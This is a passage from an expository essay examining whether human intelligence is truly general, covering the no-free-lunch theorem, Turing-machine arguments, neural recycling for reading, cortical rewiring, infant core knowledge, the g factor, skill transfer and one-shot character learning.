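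Nobody has tried scrambling the signals in a person's optic nerve, but if LeCun is right that the person could not learn to see with them, human vision depends on a domain-specific prior. Even then, the problem would not necessarily be beyond human ability. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so an engineer with a long enough recording of the scrambled signals could work out which fibres carry neighbouring points and build a device to unscramble the signals.

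### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns a searcher with a finite set of options. An unknown function f gives each option a score from a finite set of possible scores, and the searcher can learn about f only by trying options one at a time. A search algorithm is a rule that picks the next untried option on the basis of the scores so far. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of tries m, any way c of rating the scores found, and any rating k,

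Σ δ(k, c(S(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(S(f, m, b)))

where both sums run over every possible function f. S(f, m, a) is the list of scores that algorithm a has found after m tries, and δ is 1 if its two entries are equal and 0 if they are not. Each side therefore counts the functions on which an algorithm earns the rating k, and the two counts are always the same. The theorem takes no account of computing time. Wolpert had already published a similar theorem about learning from examples, which concerns accuracy on cases the learner has not seen.

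A small case shows why this is true. There are four options, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each can score 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible functions. The aim is to find a 1 within two tries. Whichever option the searcher tries first, it scores 1 in eight of the 16 functions. In the other eight, any option the searcher tries next scores 1 in four. Every method, including picking at random, therefore succeeds on 12 of the 16 functions. Whatever scores the searcher has seen, exactly half of the functions that fit them give a 1 at any untried option, so no method can use those scores to choose better.

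As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* restates the result, an algorithm that beats blind random search on some functions must do worse than random search on average over all the others.

The tie depends on including all the functions and counting them equally. Two options are neighbours if their labels differ in one digit. If we leave out the two functions in which the score changes between every pair of neighbours, fourteen remain. A searcher who tries 00 first and scores 0 has seven possible functions left. Trying the neighbour 01 next finds a 1 in three of them, while trying the opposite corner, 11, finds a 1 in four. Including the seven functions in which 00 itself scores 1, the first method succeeds on 10 of the 14 functions and the second on 11. They differ only because the two most jagged functions were removed.

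Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that when every function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the scores among the options always produces another function in the set. With four options and two possible scores, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions have this property. Practical problems usually come from sets without it, because nearby options tend to have similar scores, just as baking a cake slightly longer usually changes it only slightly.

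The theorem therefore does not directly count against general intelligence, but this does not show that people are general. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that knowing some problems are more likely than others is not enough to determine which algorithm to use. An algorithm's performance depends on how closely it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. People could be suited to a narrow set of problems or to features that nearly all real problems share, and the theorem is compatible with both.

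Wolpert's discussion of cross-validation suggests what such a shared feature could be. In cross-validation, a scientist tests several methods on data they were not fitted to and chooses the one that predicts best, while in anti-cross-validation the scientist chooses the one that predicts worst. Averaged over all possible functions, the two do equally well, yet it is hard to imagine a scientist preferring anti-cross-validation. Wolpert sees cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method and notes that nobody disputes the assumption behind it, although nobody has managed to write it down. A mind that tests its guesses against new evidence could therefore have a very wide range in this world without any advantage across all possible problems.

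Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, saying that a system that divides a finite amount among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But this is a separate argument, and it assumes that each task needs its own share. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. Learning to read, for example, takes a child a few years and then makes thousands of other skills easier to learn.

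In his original post, Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of the theorem, writing that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. He and LeCun therefore do not disagree about the theorem.

### Counting all possible functions

LeCun has also used a counting argument. He treats the input to the visual cortex as a million bits and counts the ways to sort the possible inputs into two classes. The number is so large that any brain could manage only a tiny fraction of them. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same idea when they write that people can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions.

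A smaller input makes the numbers easier to follow. An input of 64 bits, the length of eight typed characters, has 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A yes-or-no function gives one of two answers for each value, so there are 2^(2^64) such functions. Now take a system with 10^15 bits of storage, the top of the range of guesses about the brain that Turing reported. It can be in at most 2^(10^15) different states. Each state produces at most one function, so whatever the system learns, it can only ever end up with one of 2^(10^15) functions. Its share of the total is

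2^(10^15) / 2^(1.8 × 10^19) ≈ 2^(−1.8 × 10^19)

which is zero for all practical purposes.

This calculation is correct, but it uses only the amount of storage, so it applies to any physical computer as well as to brains. A data centre with 18,000 times as much storage could just about hold a complete list of answers for any function of 64 bits. Each additional bit of input would double the length of the list. For an input of 300 bits, which is less than forty characters of text, the list would have about 2 × 10^90 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Therefore no physical computer, including a rat's brain, a pocket calculator or any future AGI, can represent more than a tiny fraction of the possible functions. Because this measure gives them all practically the same score, it can't show that people are less general than machines.

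Almost all the functions in the count are also patternless. There are far fewer short programs than functions, so fewer than one function in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than its full list of answers. A learner can only memorise a patternless function entry by entry. Failing to learn these functions is a strange reason to call a learner specialised, because there is nothing in them to understand.

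### Whether people can learn anything computable

Hassabis accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every possible environment. Hassabis based his case for generality on Turing machines. In his sense, a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called both the human brain and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines.

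The human range is general in one sense. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating on paper, so anyone who can read, write and look up a rule can carry out each of its steps. With enough paper and patience, that person could run any program.

Following a program is different from finding or understanding one. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person who worked through its program by hand at one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. The moves would be excellent, but the person would not need to understand them or be able to devise the program. A home computer from the 1980s can also run any program that fits in its memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The ability to run any program is therefore too common to be what people mean by general intelligence.

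Hassabis claimed something stronger, that a general system can *learn* anything computable. Taken literally, this is false for every learner that is itself a program, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program always predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A second program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program produces it, but the predictor gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. If what a brain does is computable, which some critics deny, people face the same limit.

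Hassabis is right on a weaker reading of his claim. A person with unlimited time and paper could be taught any computable skill, because a teacher could hand over the program. But this again shows only that people can follow instructions.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but mainly argue that the equivalence would not matter, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that even simple forms of planning are intractable in the worst case, meaning that the computation required grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to carry out. These are sound objections to a claim that assumes unlimited resources, but they apply equally to computers.

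The Turing-machine reply does show that many human limits are quantitative. People can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads because they run out of working memory, and a sheet of paper solves the problem. An animal that could not follow written rules would gain nothing from the paper.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to create new explanations as well as follow rules. In his view, they could in principle understand anything that any other being could. An alien or a machine might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for both with computers and time. An idea would remain out of reach only if understanding it required something that no amount of speed or memory could provide. Deutsch rules this out because a universal computer can carry out any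 process that a mind could.

Deutsch compares human thought to other systems that became universal after a modest improvement. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. He believes human thought became universal in a similar way, which would explain why brains that evolved on the savannah can do astrophysics.

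The evidence for universal explanation is much weaker than for universal computation. Turing defined computation exactly and proved that a universal machine was possible, but nobody has a definition of explanation that would allow a similar proof. Deutsch's argument about speed and memory also needs a step from carrying out a process to understanding it, and the person who runs Deep Blue on paper carries out the process without understanding it.

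The disagreement depends on whether every explanation can be split into pieces small enough for human attention. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand why checking those cases settles the question, but they rely on computers to do the checking. Deutsch could reasonably call that understanding. A critic could reply that a mind able to take in all the cases at once would see something in them that people miss. Neither can point to a known truth that people have proved unable to understand, but a critic would expect this if people can't recognise such truths.

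### Tasks that no person can learn

Yampolskiy looks for such limits by examining tasks. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything another agent can learn, so a single task that some machine can learn and no person can would show that people are not general. He lists several things narrow AI systems could already do by 2020: estimate a person's face from a voice recording, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict someone's age, sex and smoking status from a picture of the back of the eye. He thinks people without computers could not do these things at all and are unlikely to learn.

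It is hard to prove that nobody could learn a task, since people may never have practised it. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person can process what the task requires, then showing that even a life of 120 years would be too short. That could work for tasks with huge amounts of data, but it would establish a limit only on unaided people. It would not establish a limit on what people can understand or do with instruments, since people built the systems in his list.

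Chollet's other evidence is about problems that people can attempt but handle badly. One involves the travelling salesperson problem, in which the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of points. When researchers asked for the *longest* route instead, people did much worse, and the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point outperformed them. The two versions are almost identical in form, so a fully general problem solver should not find one so much harder. This is good evidence that human skill at finding routes comes partly from specific priors.

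However, no finite system could be an AGI by Yampolskiy's definition, which requires it to be able to learn everything that any other system can learn. A machine with more memory could always memorise a longer list. He restricts the definition to what an agent can learn efficiently, but that does not help, because memorising a list takes only as long as reading it. The human example therefore can't show that AGI in this sense is achievable.

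Yampolskiy also argues that an AI combining all the narrow skills of 2020 would beat any individual person on average across all possible problems, and that it would escape the no-free-lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms. Wolpert's analysis rules this out, because a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so its average performance over all possible problems is the same as any other algorithm's. Such a combination could still beat any one person across the problems that people care about.

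### What is left of the two positions

LeCun is right that people are not universal learners. Human vision and route-finding seem to depend on built-in expectations, and people play chess far below the best possible level. The human example therefore doesn't prove that a universal intelligence can exist. LeCun's stronger claim, that human generality is an illusion, depends on comparing people with a standard that no physical system could meet.

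*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar demand when it argues that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality. One of its reasons is that humans succeed at tasks such as conversation only because of regularities in their environment. But the no-free-lunch theorem implies that every successful learner depends on regularities. The paper is more persuasive when it points out that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed meaning.

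Hassabis's claim that brains could learn anything computable is untenable, but he can still claim that people learn to do many things that evolution never prepared them for, and that they can often get around their limits once they find them. This is enough for the argument from the human example, in which general intelligence means the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. LeCun has since endorsed a similar standard for intelligence itself. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argued in 2026 that intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and cited a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

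## What lets one brain learn many skills

The same brain can learn to read, drive a car and do algebra, although humans did not evolve to do any of these. One explanation is that people have a general method of learning that works on almost any material. Another is that they have many specialised mechanisms, which psychologists call modules, and that together these happen to handle a wide range of tasks. Engineers would probably find one general method easier to copy than many modules.

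### Reading and arithmetic

Writing is a little over 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last two centuries, so a reading module has had no time to evolve. Yet according to *The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018), all literate adults have a brain region specialised for strings of letters. It lies in the visual part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. To watch it develop, the researchers scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year of school. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* reports that in studies of this kind, areas that had previously responded preferentially to pictures of tools or limbs developed a preference for words.

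Stanislas Dehaene proposes that a new skill takes over part of an older circuit that does similar enough work, a process he calls neuronal recycling. Reading uses a circuit that recognises combinations of visual features. Because the old and new uses compete for space, learning to read should weaken some of the circuit's older functions. *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* tested this by comparing 10 illiterate adults with 22 who had learned to read as adults and 31 who had learned as children. Literacy strengthened the response to writing in the left hemisphere and slightly reduced the response to faces at the same spot, but it also strengthened visual responses more broadly. According to *The reading brain*, people keep the region's original functions when they learn to read, but nobody knows where those functions go.

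Arithmetic is also related to an older ability to judge approximate number. *Mathematical brains*, in The Transmitter, describes how monkeys can judge whether two displays contain the same number of items but make mistakes when the numbers are close, such as 4 and 5. Their brains contain cells that each respond most to one number and somewhat less to its neighbours. People have a similar map of approximate number in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. Dehaene, Molko and colleagues report in *Arithmetic and the brain* that part of this area becomes active in all number tasks, so written arithmetic may have repurposed it.

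Dehaene concludes that the brain is much more constrained than people think. In Scientific American's *Your Brain on Books*, he says that "culture evolved to be learnable by the brain". If so, writing systems suit the visual system because people kept the ones learners could master. This weakens Sutskever's case for general learning, which relied on recent skills such as mathematics.

Reusing existing circuits still requires a general method. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* found that untrained monkeys have visual cells that could support some processing of letters. Monkeys also have cells that respond to number. Yet they don't read or do algebra, so something else must allow people to retune these circuits for new purposes.

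### When cortex receives unfamiliar signals

If cortex can learn from any kind of input, a region that loses its usual input should be able to process other kinds. This seems to happen in blind people who read Braille, the alphabet of raised dots. Brain scans of people blind from early life showed activity in visual cortex when they told things apart by touch. In sighted people doing the same tasks, visual cortex became less active.

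Activity alone does not show that a brain region contributes to a task, so researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt visual cortex while blind people read Braille. Hurley and Noë write in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* that the readers made mistakes and perceived dots as missing, extra or nonsensical, while the same pulses had no effect on touch in sighted people.

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) doubt that visual cortex had become touch cortex. Pulses over visual cortex doubled the number of Braille reading errors compared with pulses into the air, and did more harm than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand. That would be strange if visual cortex were only assisting with touch. A later experiment found that pulses over visual cortex also interfered with understanding words, so the Braille errors may have come from disrupted language processing.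 The effects of repeated pulses also spread beyond their target.

Sighted adults can recruit visual areas for Braille too. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* followed 29 of them through a nine-month course and interpreted the changes as reorganisation. Makin and Krakauer instead conclude from such results that if a sighted person's reading area can respond to touch after some training, it probably had that capacity all along. They also cite children born with dense cataracts that were removed as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately and experienced some of the same visual illusions as other people, which suggests that their visual cortex had not lost its original function.

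Experiments on ferrets allow a more direct test, because the experimenter controls the wiring. Researchers removed the normal input to a newborn ferret's auditory thalamus, which relays signals to auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, and auditory cortex received visual signals. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared four rewired ferrets with three normal ones. In normal visual cortex, cells respond best to lines at a particular angle, and cells with similar preferences lie together in an orderly map. The rewired auditory cortex also developed such a map. Its cells were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly, with a quarter as many points per square millimetre where the areas for different angles meet.

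The same laboratory tested whether the animals could use these signals. The experimenters trained ferrets with one rewired hemisphere to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights that reached the normal hemisphere. They then showed lights that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light, not sound. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through this pathway, though their vision through it was less sharp than normal. When the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to those lights but still responded to sounds.

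This is strong evidence that signals from the senses help determine what a region of cortex becomes, but it does not show that any region can take on any task. Makin and Krakauer point out that visual and auditory cortex have a similar basic architecture, and that nobody knows whether the surgery would have worked with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They think, as the original experimenters had also suggested, that visual and auditory cortex perform similar computations on whatever signals they receive. That counts against the idea that the cortex starts out blank, but a computation that works on both sight and sound is fairly general.

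Evidence from deaf cats suggests that an area of cortex can switch to signals from another sense much more readily than it can change what it does with them. One part of a cat's auditory cortex normally helps it locate sounds. Cooling that part to switch it off made cats born deaf worse at locating things by sight, but had no such effect in hearing cats. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first reach the cortex, made no difference to the deaf cats' vision.

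### What infants expect

Researchers also study infants to find out what the brain supplies before teaching begins. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that infants have core knowledge, a small set of built-in systems for understanding things like objects, number and agents. Chollet's ARC puzzles rely on the same kinds of knowledge. Infants can't explain what they expect, so experimenters measure how long they look at an event, assuming that infants look longer at events that surprise them.

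- Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported in 1985 that five-month-olds expect hidden objects to remain solid. The infants first watched a screen swing through a half-circle. The experimenters then placed a box behind it. Infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing straight through the box than when it stopped on reaching it, although the full swing was the more familiar movement.
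- Karen Wynn tested number in 1992. Five-month-olds saw a doll, then a screen that hid it, and then a hand adding a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if only one doll was there.
- Amanda Woodward's 1998 study concerned agents. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then the toys changed places. They looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it followed the original one to its new position. A rod that moved in the same way did not produce this pattern.

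These results show early expectations, but five months is long enough to learn a lot about objects. Looking time is also an indirect measure, since infants may look longer at a display for reasons unrelated to number or solidity. Chicks provide a better test of what is innate, because experimenters can control everything they see after hatching. In 2009, Rosa Rugani and colleagues raised chicks with five identical balls, which the chicks treated as companions. A few days after hatching, the chicks usually approached whichever of two screens hid more balls, even after watching experimenters move some from one screen to the other. The chick results don't prove that human infants have the same abilities at birth, but they do show that brains can form such expectations with very little experience.

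### Whether a purely general learner could work

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, gave three arguments in *Origins of Domain Specificity* (1994) that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have survived.

A learner improves by noticing its errors, but what counts as an error differs between choosing food, choosing a mate and helping a relative, and no single observable sign of success covers them all. Some important facts also do not show up in any one life. Children of close relatives have worse health on average, but a person would need to compare many families over many years to discover this, and by then it would be too late to choose a different partner. Natural selection can build in an aversion to mating with close relatives because it acts on the results of many lives. A learner also has too many possibilities to try. With ten possible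 actions at each of twelve steps, it has a trillion plans to choose from and needs some guide to which ones to ignore.

Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald replied in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (2005). They accept that people have many modules, but argue that evolution could supply goals without specifying how to reach them. Hunger, pain and affection signal whether things are going well, and a general mechanism can then search for ways to get more of what feels good. Turing's child machine had a similar design, with a teacher supplying the rewards. Such a mechanism makes mistakes, but it is useful for problems that earlier generations never met. One of Chiappe and MacDonald's examples is working memory, which holds information while a person uses it and can combine the output of several modules.

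They also point out that animals can learn links between events that were unconnected in their evolutionary past, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever produces food. Even this kind of learning has built-in biases. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour, whereas rats that received electric shocks avoided the light and noise. The method of learning was the same, but the rats more readily linked illness with taste than with sights and sounds.

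The reply deals well with the problem of success. It also deals partly with the number of possibilities, because a general preference for simple or familiar plans can narrow a search. But it does not explain how anyone could learn about the dangers of inbreeding from personal experience, so Cosmides and Tooby have a good argument that some knowledge must be built in. They do not show that most human learning depends on mechanisms specific to one domain.

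### What the g factor measures

People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern and attributed it to a single underlying function, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations* recounts. Researchers use factor analysis to extract the g factor from such scores.

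Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and their scores have these correlations, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

| | Puzzles | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Puzzles | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | | | 0.30 |

Factor analysis looks for one unobserved quantity that could account for all six numbers. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with that quantity. If the quantity is the only thing two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Vocabulary's loading is therefore

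√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8

Dividing vocabulary's correlations by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for puzzles, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for memory. The two correlations not used so far match the products of these loadings, which are 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for puzzles and memory and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for arithmetic and memory. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores associated with the factor. This share is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for memory, and averages about 44% over the four tests.

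In real scores, similar tests correlate with each other more than one factor predicts. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores collected over much of the twentieth century. He found a hierarchy with three levels. The bottom level contained dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span. The middle level contained about eight broad ones, including reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, visual perception and speed. The broad abilities also correlated with each other, so he put a general factor at the top. His hierarchy later became part of the theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI.

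Carroll's work makes it hard to deny that a general factor, g, exists in test scores, but what it represents is much less clear. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues observe that a century of research has produced no agreement on where g comes from or how it operates in the brain.

### Two explanations without a single general ability

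Tests can produce a general factor even when no ability is common to all of them. For example, three unrelated mental processes, A, B and C, might vary equally among people. If one test score is the sum of A and B, another the sum of B and C, and a third the sum of A and C, no process contributes to all three tests. Each pair of tests shares one process out of two, so every correlation is 0.5. A single factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each test reproduces these correlations perfectly, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

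Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed this idea into process overlap theory. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that, under this theory, a test question usually requires several processes, some domain-general and some domain-specific, and no single process is necessary for every question. The domain-general ones are mostly executive processes, which control attention and working memory. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that strength in one of these cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose a puzzle requires remembering a goal and ignoring a distraction, and a person manages the first 90% of the time and the second 30%. If the two are independent, that person will solve 27% of such puzzles, and a perfect memory for goals would raise this only to 30%. A weak executive process therefore limits performance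 on many tests, so people who score low on one test tend to score low on others.

Critics of earlier theories of this type cited very narrow tests that load highly on g, although a narrow test should draw on few processes. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure those findings are robust. Process overlap theory has no single general ability, but it includes several processes that serve many kinds of task, so it supports a purely modular view of the mind less than it may appear to.

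Van der Maas and colleagues favour mutualism, in which abilities begin separately and help each other grow. Vocabulary may help a child reason, for example, and better reasoning may help the child work out the meanings of new words. In their model, the level x of ability i changes over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit K, which depends on genes and environment. The rate of growth is a. The sum adds up the help from every other ability j, and M is the strength of that help. When growth stops, each ability has reached xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, which is its own limit plus the help it gets from the rest.

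Suppose two people both have a limit of 10 for vocabulary, but one has a limit of 5 for reasoning and the other has a limit of 10. Each ability adds a fifth of its level to the other. The first person ends up with about 11.5 for vocabulary and 7.3 for reasoning, and the second with 12.5 for both. The second person has the larger vocabulary only because of a higher limit for reasoning. In a population where the two limits vary equally but are uncorrelated, the final levels of the two abilities would correlate at about 0.38.

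Test scores taken at one time cannot always decide between these theories. Van der Maas and colleagues note that if all the interactions have the same strength, mutualism predicts the same pattern of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Repeated testing is more informative. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 566 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a general factor did. But this evidence covers only two abilities and a period after most childhood development is over. Gilles Gignac has objected that g is stable from about age three, whereas mutualism seems to predict weaker correlations in young children. Van der Maas and Kan dispute that premise.

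### Differences among people and the workings of one mind

Whichever theory is right, g describes how people differ and does not by itself describe how any one person thinks. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that, under the theory of general intelligence, a factor found in such differences is interpreted as an ability inside each person. This interpretation needs separate evidence. If half of the people taking a set of tests had not slept the night before, they would probably do worse on all of them, which would help produce a general factor. That factor would not show that sleep is the mechanism by which people learn algebra.

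If everyone had exactly the same powerful, general method of learning, it would explain how each person acquires skills. But because the method would not vary between people, it could not explain differences in their test scores, and factor analysis would not detect it. The argument that human cognition shows general intelligence is achievable therefore does not depend on g, and an engineer who learned exactly what g is might still not know how people learn.

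Van der Maas and colleagues compare two ways of interpreting a factor. Several poor thermometers rise and fall together because of a real quantity, the temperature. An economic index also summarises many measurements, but it does not cause companies to succeed or fail. Spearman treated g as something like temperature, whereas mutualism and process overlap make it more like an index.

### How far skills transfer

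Research on chess suggests that practice gives experts something much more specific than a general ability that would help with unrelated skills. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. For positions from the middle of real games, a master correctly placed about 16 pieces at the first attempt and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage largely disappeared. The advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces rather than from a much better memory in general. Sala and Gobet write in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) that expert players know tens of thousands of such groups.

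Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Chess may make people cleverer, or cleverer people may be more likely to take it up and do well. To find out, Sala and Gobet combined the results of training experiments with children. They distinguished near transfer, to tasks closely related to the trained skill, from far transfer, to tasks that have little in common with it.

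The effect of training depended heavily on the comparison group. Children who learned music improved on other skills by 0.25 standard deviations more than children who did nothing special, but by only 0.03 more than children who had some other new activity. For working-memory training, the advantages were 0.18 and 0.05. A new activity can raise scores through excitement or the expectation of improvement, so the smaller numbers are better estimates of the training's own effect. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by about 0.45 standard deviations. Only one chess study used a comparison group that had another new activity, and it found an effect of 0.10.

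Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report a larger analysis that combined 14 earlier ones, with 21,968 participants. It covered training in working memory, music, chess, video games and exercise games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections. It fell to zero when the analysis included only active comparison groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The remaining differences between types of training were no larger than expected by chance.

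This is good evidence against the idea that any demanding practice improves the mind as a whole, at least in training programmes, which are much shorter than schooling. It is not evidence against a general method of learning, because a child could use such a method to learn a lot about chess without improving the method itself. People's breadth would then come from being able to learn each skill separately, rather than from one skill improving others.

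### Expertise as accumulated patterns

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) uses evidence of this kind to challenge the common view that intelligence means doing "more with less", which David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell defended in 2025. Their main example is the inverse-square law, one simple rule that applies by analogy to gravity, electric charge and sound. They contrast this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which gain abilities only by adding more parts, and think that large language models may be closer to these assemblages. Kilov replies that most human intelligence is also like these assemblages.

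People often miss analogies. In experiments published in 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. When people were told to use the story as a hint, all of them succeeded in one experiment, and 76% gave a full or partial solution in another. Kilov emphasises how rarely people noticed the connection, but the results also show that people could apply an unfamiliar analogy once someone pointed it out.

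Expert skill can be narrow too. Kilov cites a study in which radiologists were no better than other people at finding the character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures, despite their practice at searching X-rays. When researchers arbitrarily changed the rules of bridge, better players had more trouble adapting. Experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov argues that harder tasks leave fewer acceptable responses, so the knowledge behind expert performance must be more specialised. Experts look flexible because they have met so many variations that a situation new to an observer is familiar to them.

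Some of Kilov's other evidence is weaker. Surgeons' experience did not predict their performance on a simulator for keyhole surgery, but another study he cites found that simulator scores poorly predicted performance on real patients, so the problem may be with the simulator. He also discusses Garry Kasparov, who beat an opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess but only drew 3–3 with him a month later, when both players could use computers. Kilov takes this to show that Kasparov's superiority rested on recognising patterns and calculating quickly. But the computers mainly took over the calculation, so the match is weak evidence about pattern recognition, and six games are a small sample.

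Scientific discovery seems to be the best example of people doing more with less. Kilov argues that it may depend largely on producing many ideas and keeping the few that work. A study of scientists' careers found that a scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. A few scientists might therefore have several great successes partly by luck. Kilov compares them to people who get at least 15 heads in 20 coin tosses, which he says about ten in ten thousand people would do. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point. But the random timing of a scientist's best work doesn't show that the work lacked a unifying idea, and Kilov accepts that the inverse-square law is an example of one.

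Kilov concludes that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised modules and no common principles. He argues that if people count as intelligent because of their narrow skills, such a machine should too. This follows if general intelligence means having many skills, but not if it means being able to learn new ones, because his evidence is mostly about what experts know after years of practice rather than how they learned it. The radiologist who is no better than anyone else at finding Waldo could still learn bridge, tax law or Portuguese. A machine with a million fixed modules would have these skills only if someone had already built the modules for them.

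## How much experience people and machines need to learn

People often become competent at an unfamiliar task after very little practice. In his 2025 conversation with Patel, Sutskever gave the example of a teenager who is ready to drive after about ten hours. Waymo's self-driving cars had covered 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, and billions more in simulation, before the company opened a driverless service to the general public later that year. Some of that mileage was for safety testing rather than training, but the gap is too wide for testing alone to explain.

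Sutskever argued that people are good learners, even if they don't know a lot. He imagined two students of competitive programming who both do well, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought AI models were an even more extreme version of the first. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. These were his impressions of 2025 models, not measurements.

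### One example of a new character

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum measured how well people and programs learn a new written character from a single example. They used 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. The learner saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 drawings by someone else, all from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, a neural network designed for such comparisons 8%, and a more ordinary network 13.5%.

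Lake and colleagues also wrote a program that was wrong only 3.3% of the time. It treated each character as a series of pen strokes, and had learned from 30 other alphabets which strokes are common and how they tend to join. Given a new character, it worked out which strokes had probably produced the drawing, then calculated how well the same strokes, made slightly differently, would explain each of the 20 candidates. It could also draw new versions of a character. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

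A machine could already match people at learning a character from one example, but its designers had told it that characters consist of strokes. Neural networks without that built-in knowledge took longer. When the same researchers reviewed the field in 2019, networks did very well on an easier version of the test, in which the wrong answers came from other alphabets, but none matched people on the original.

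### Words heard and words read

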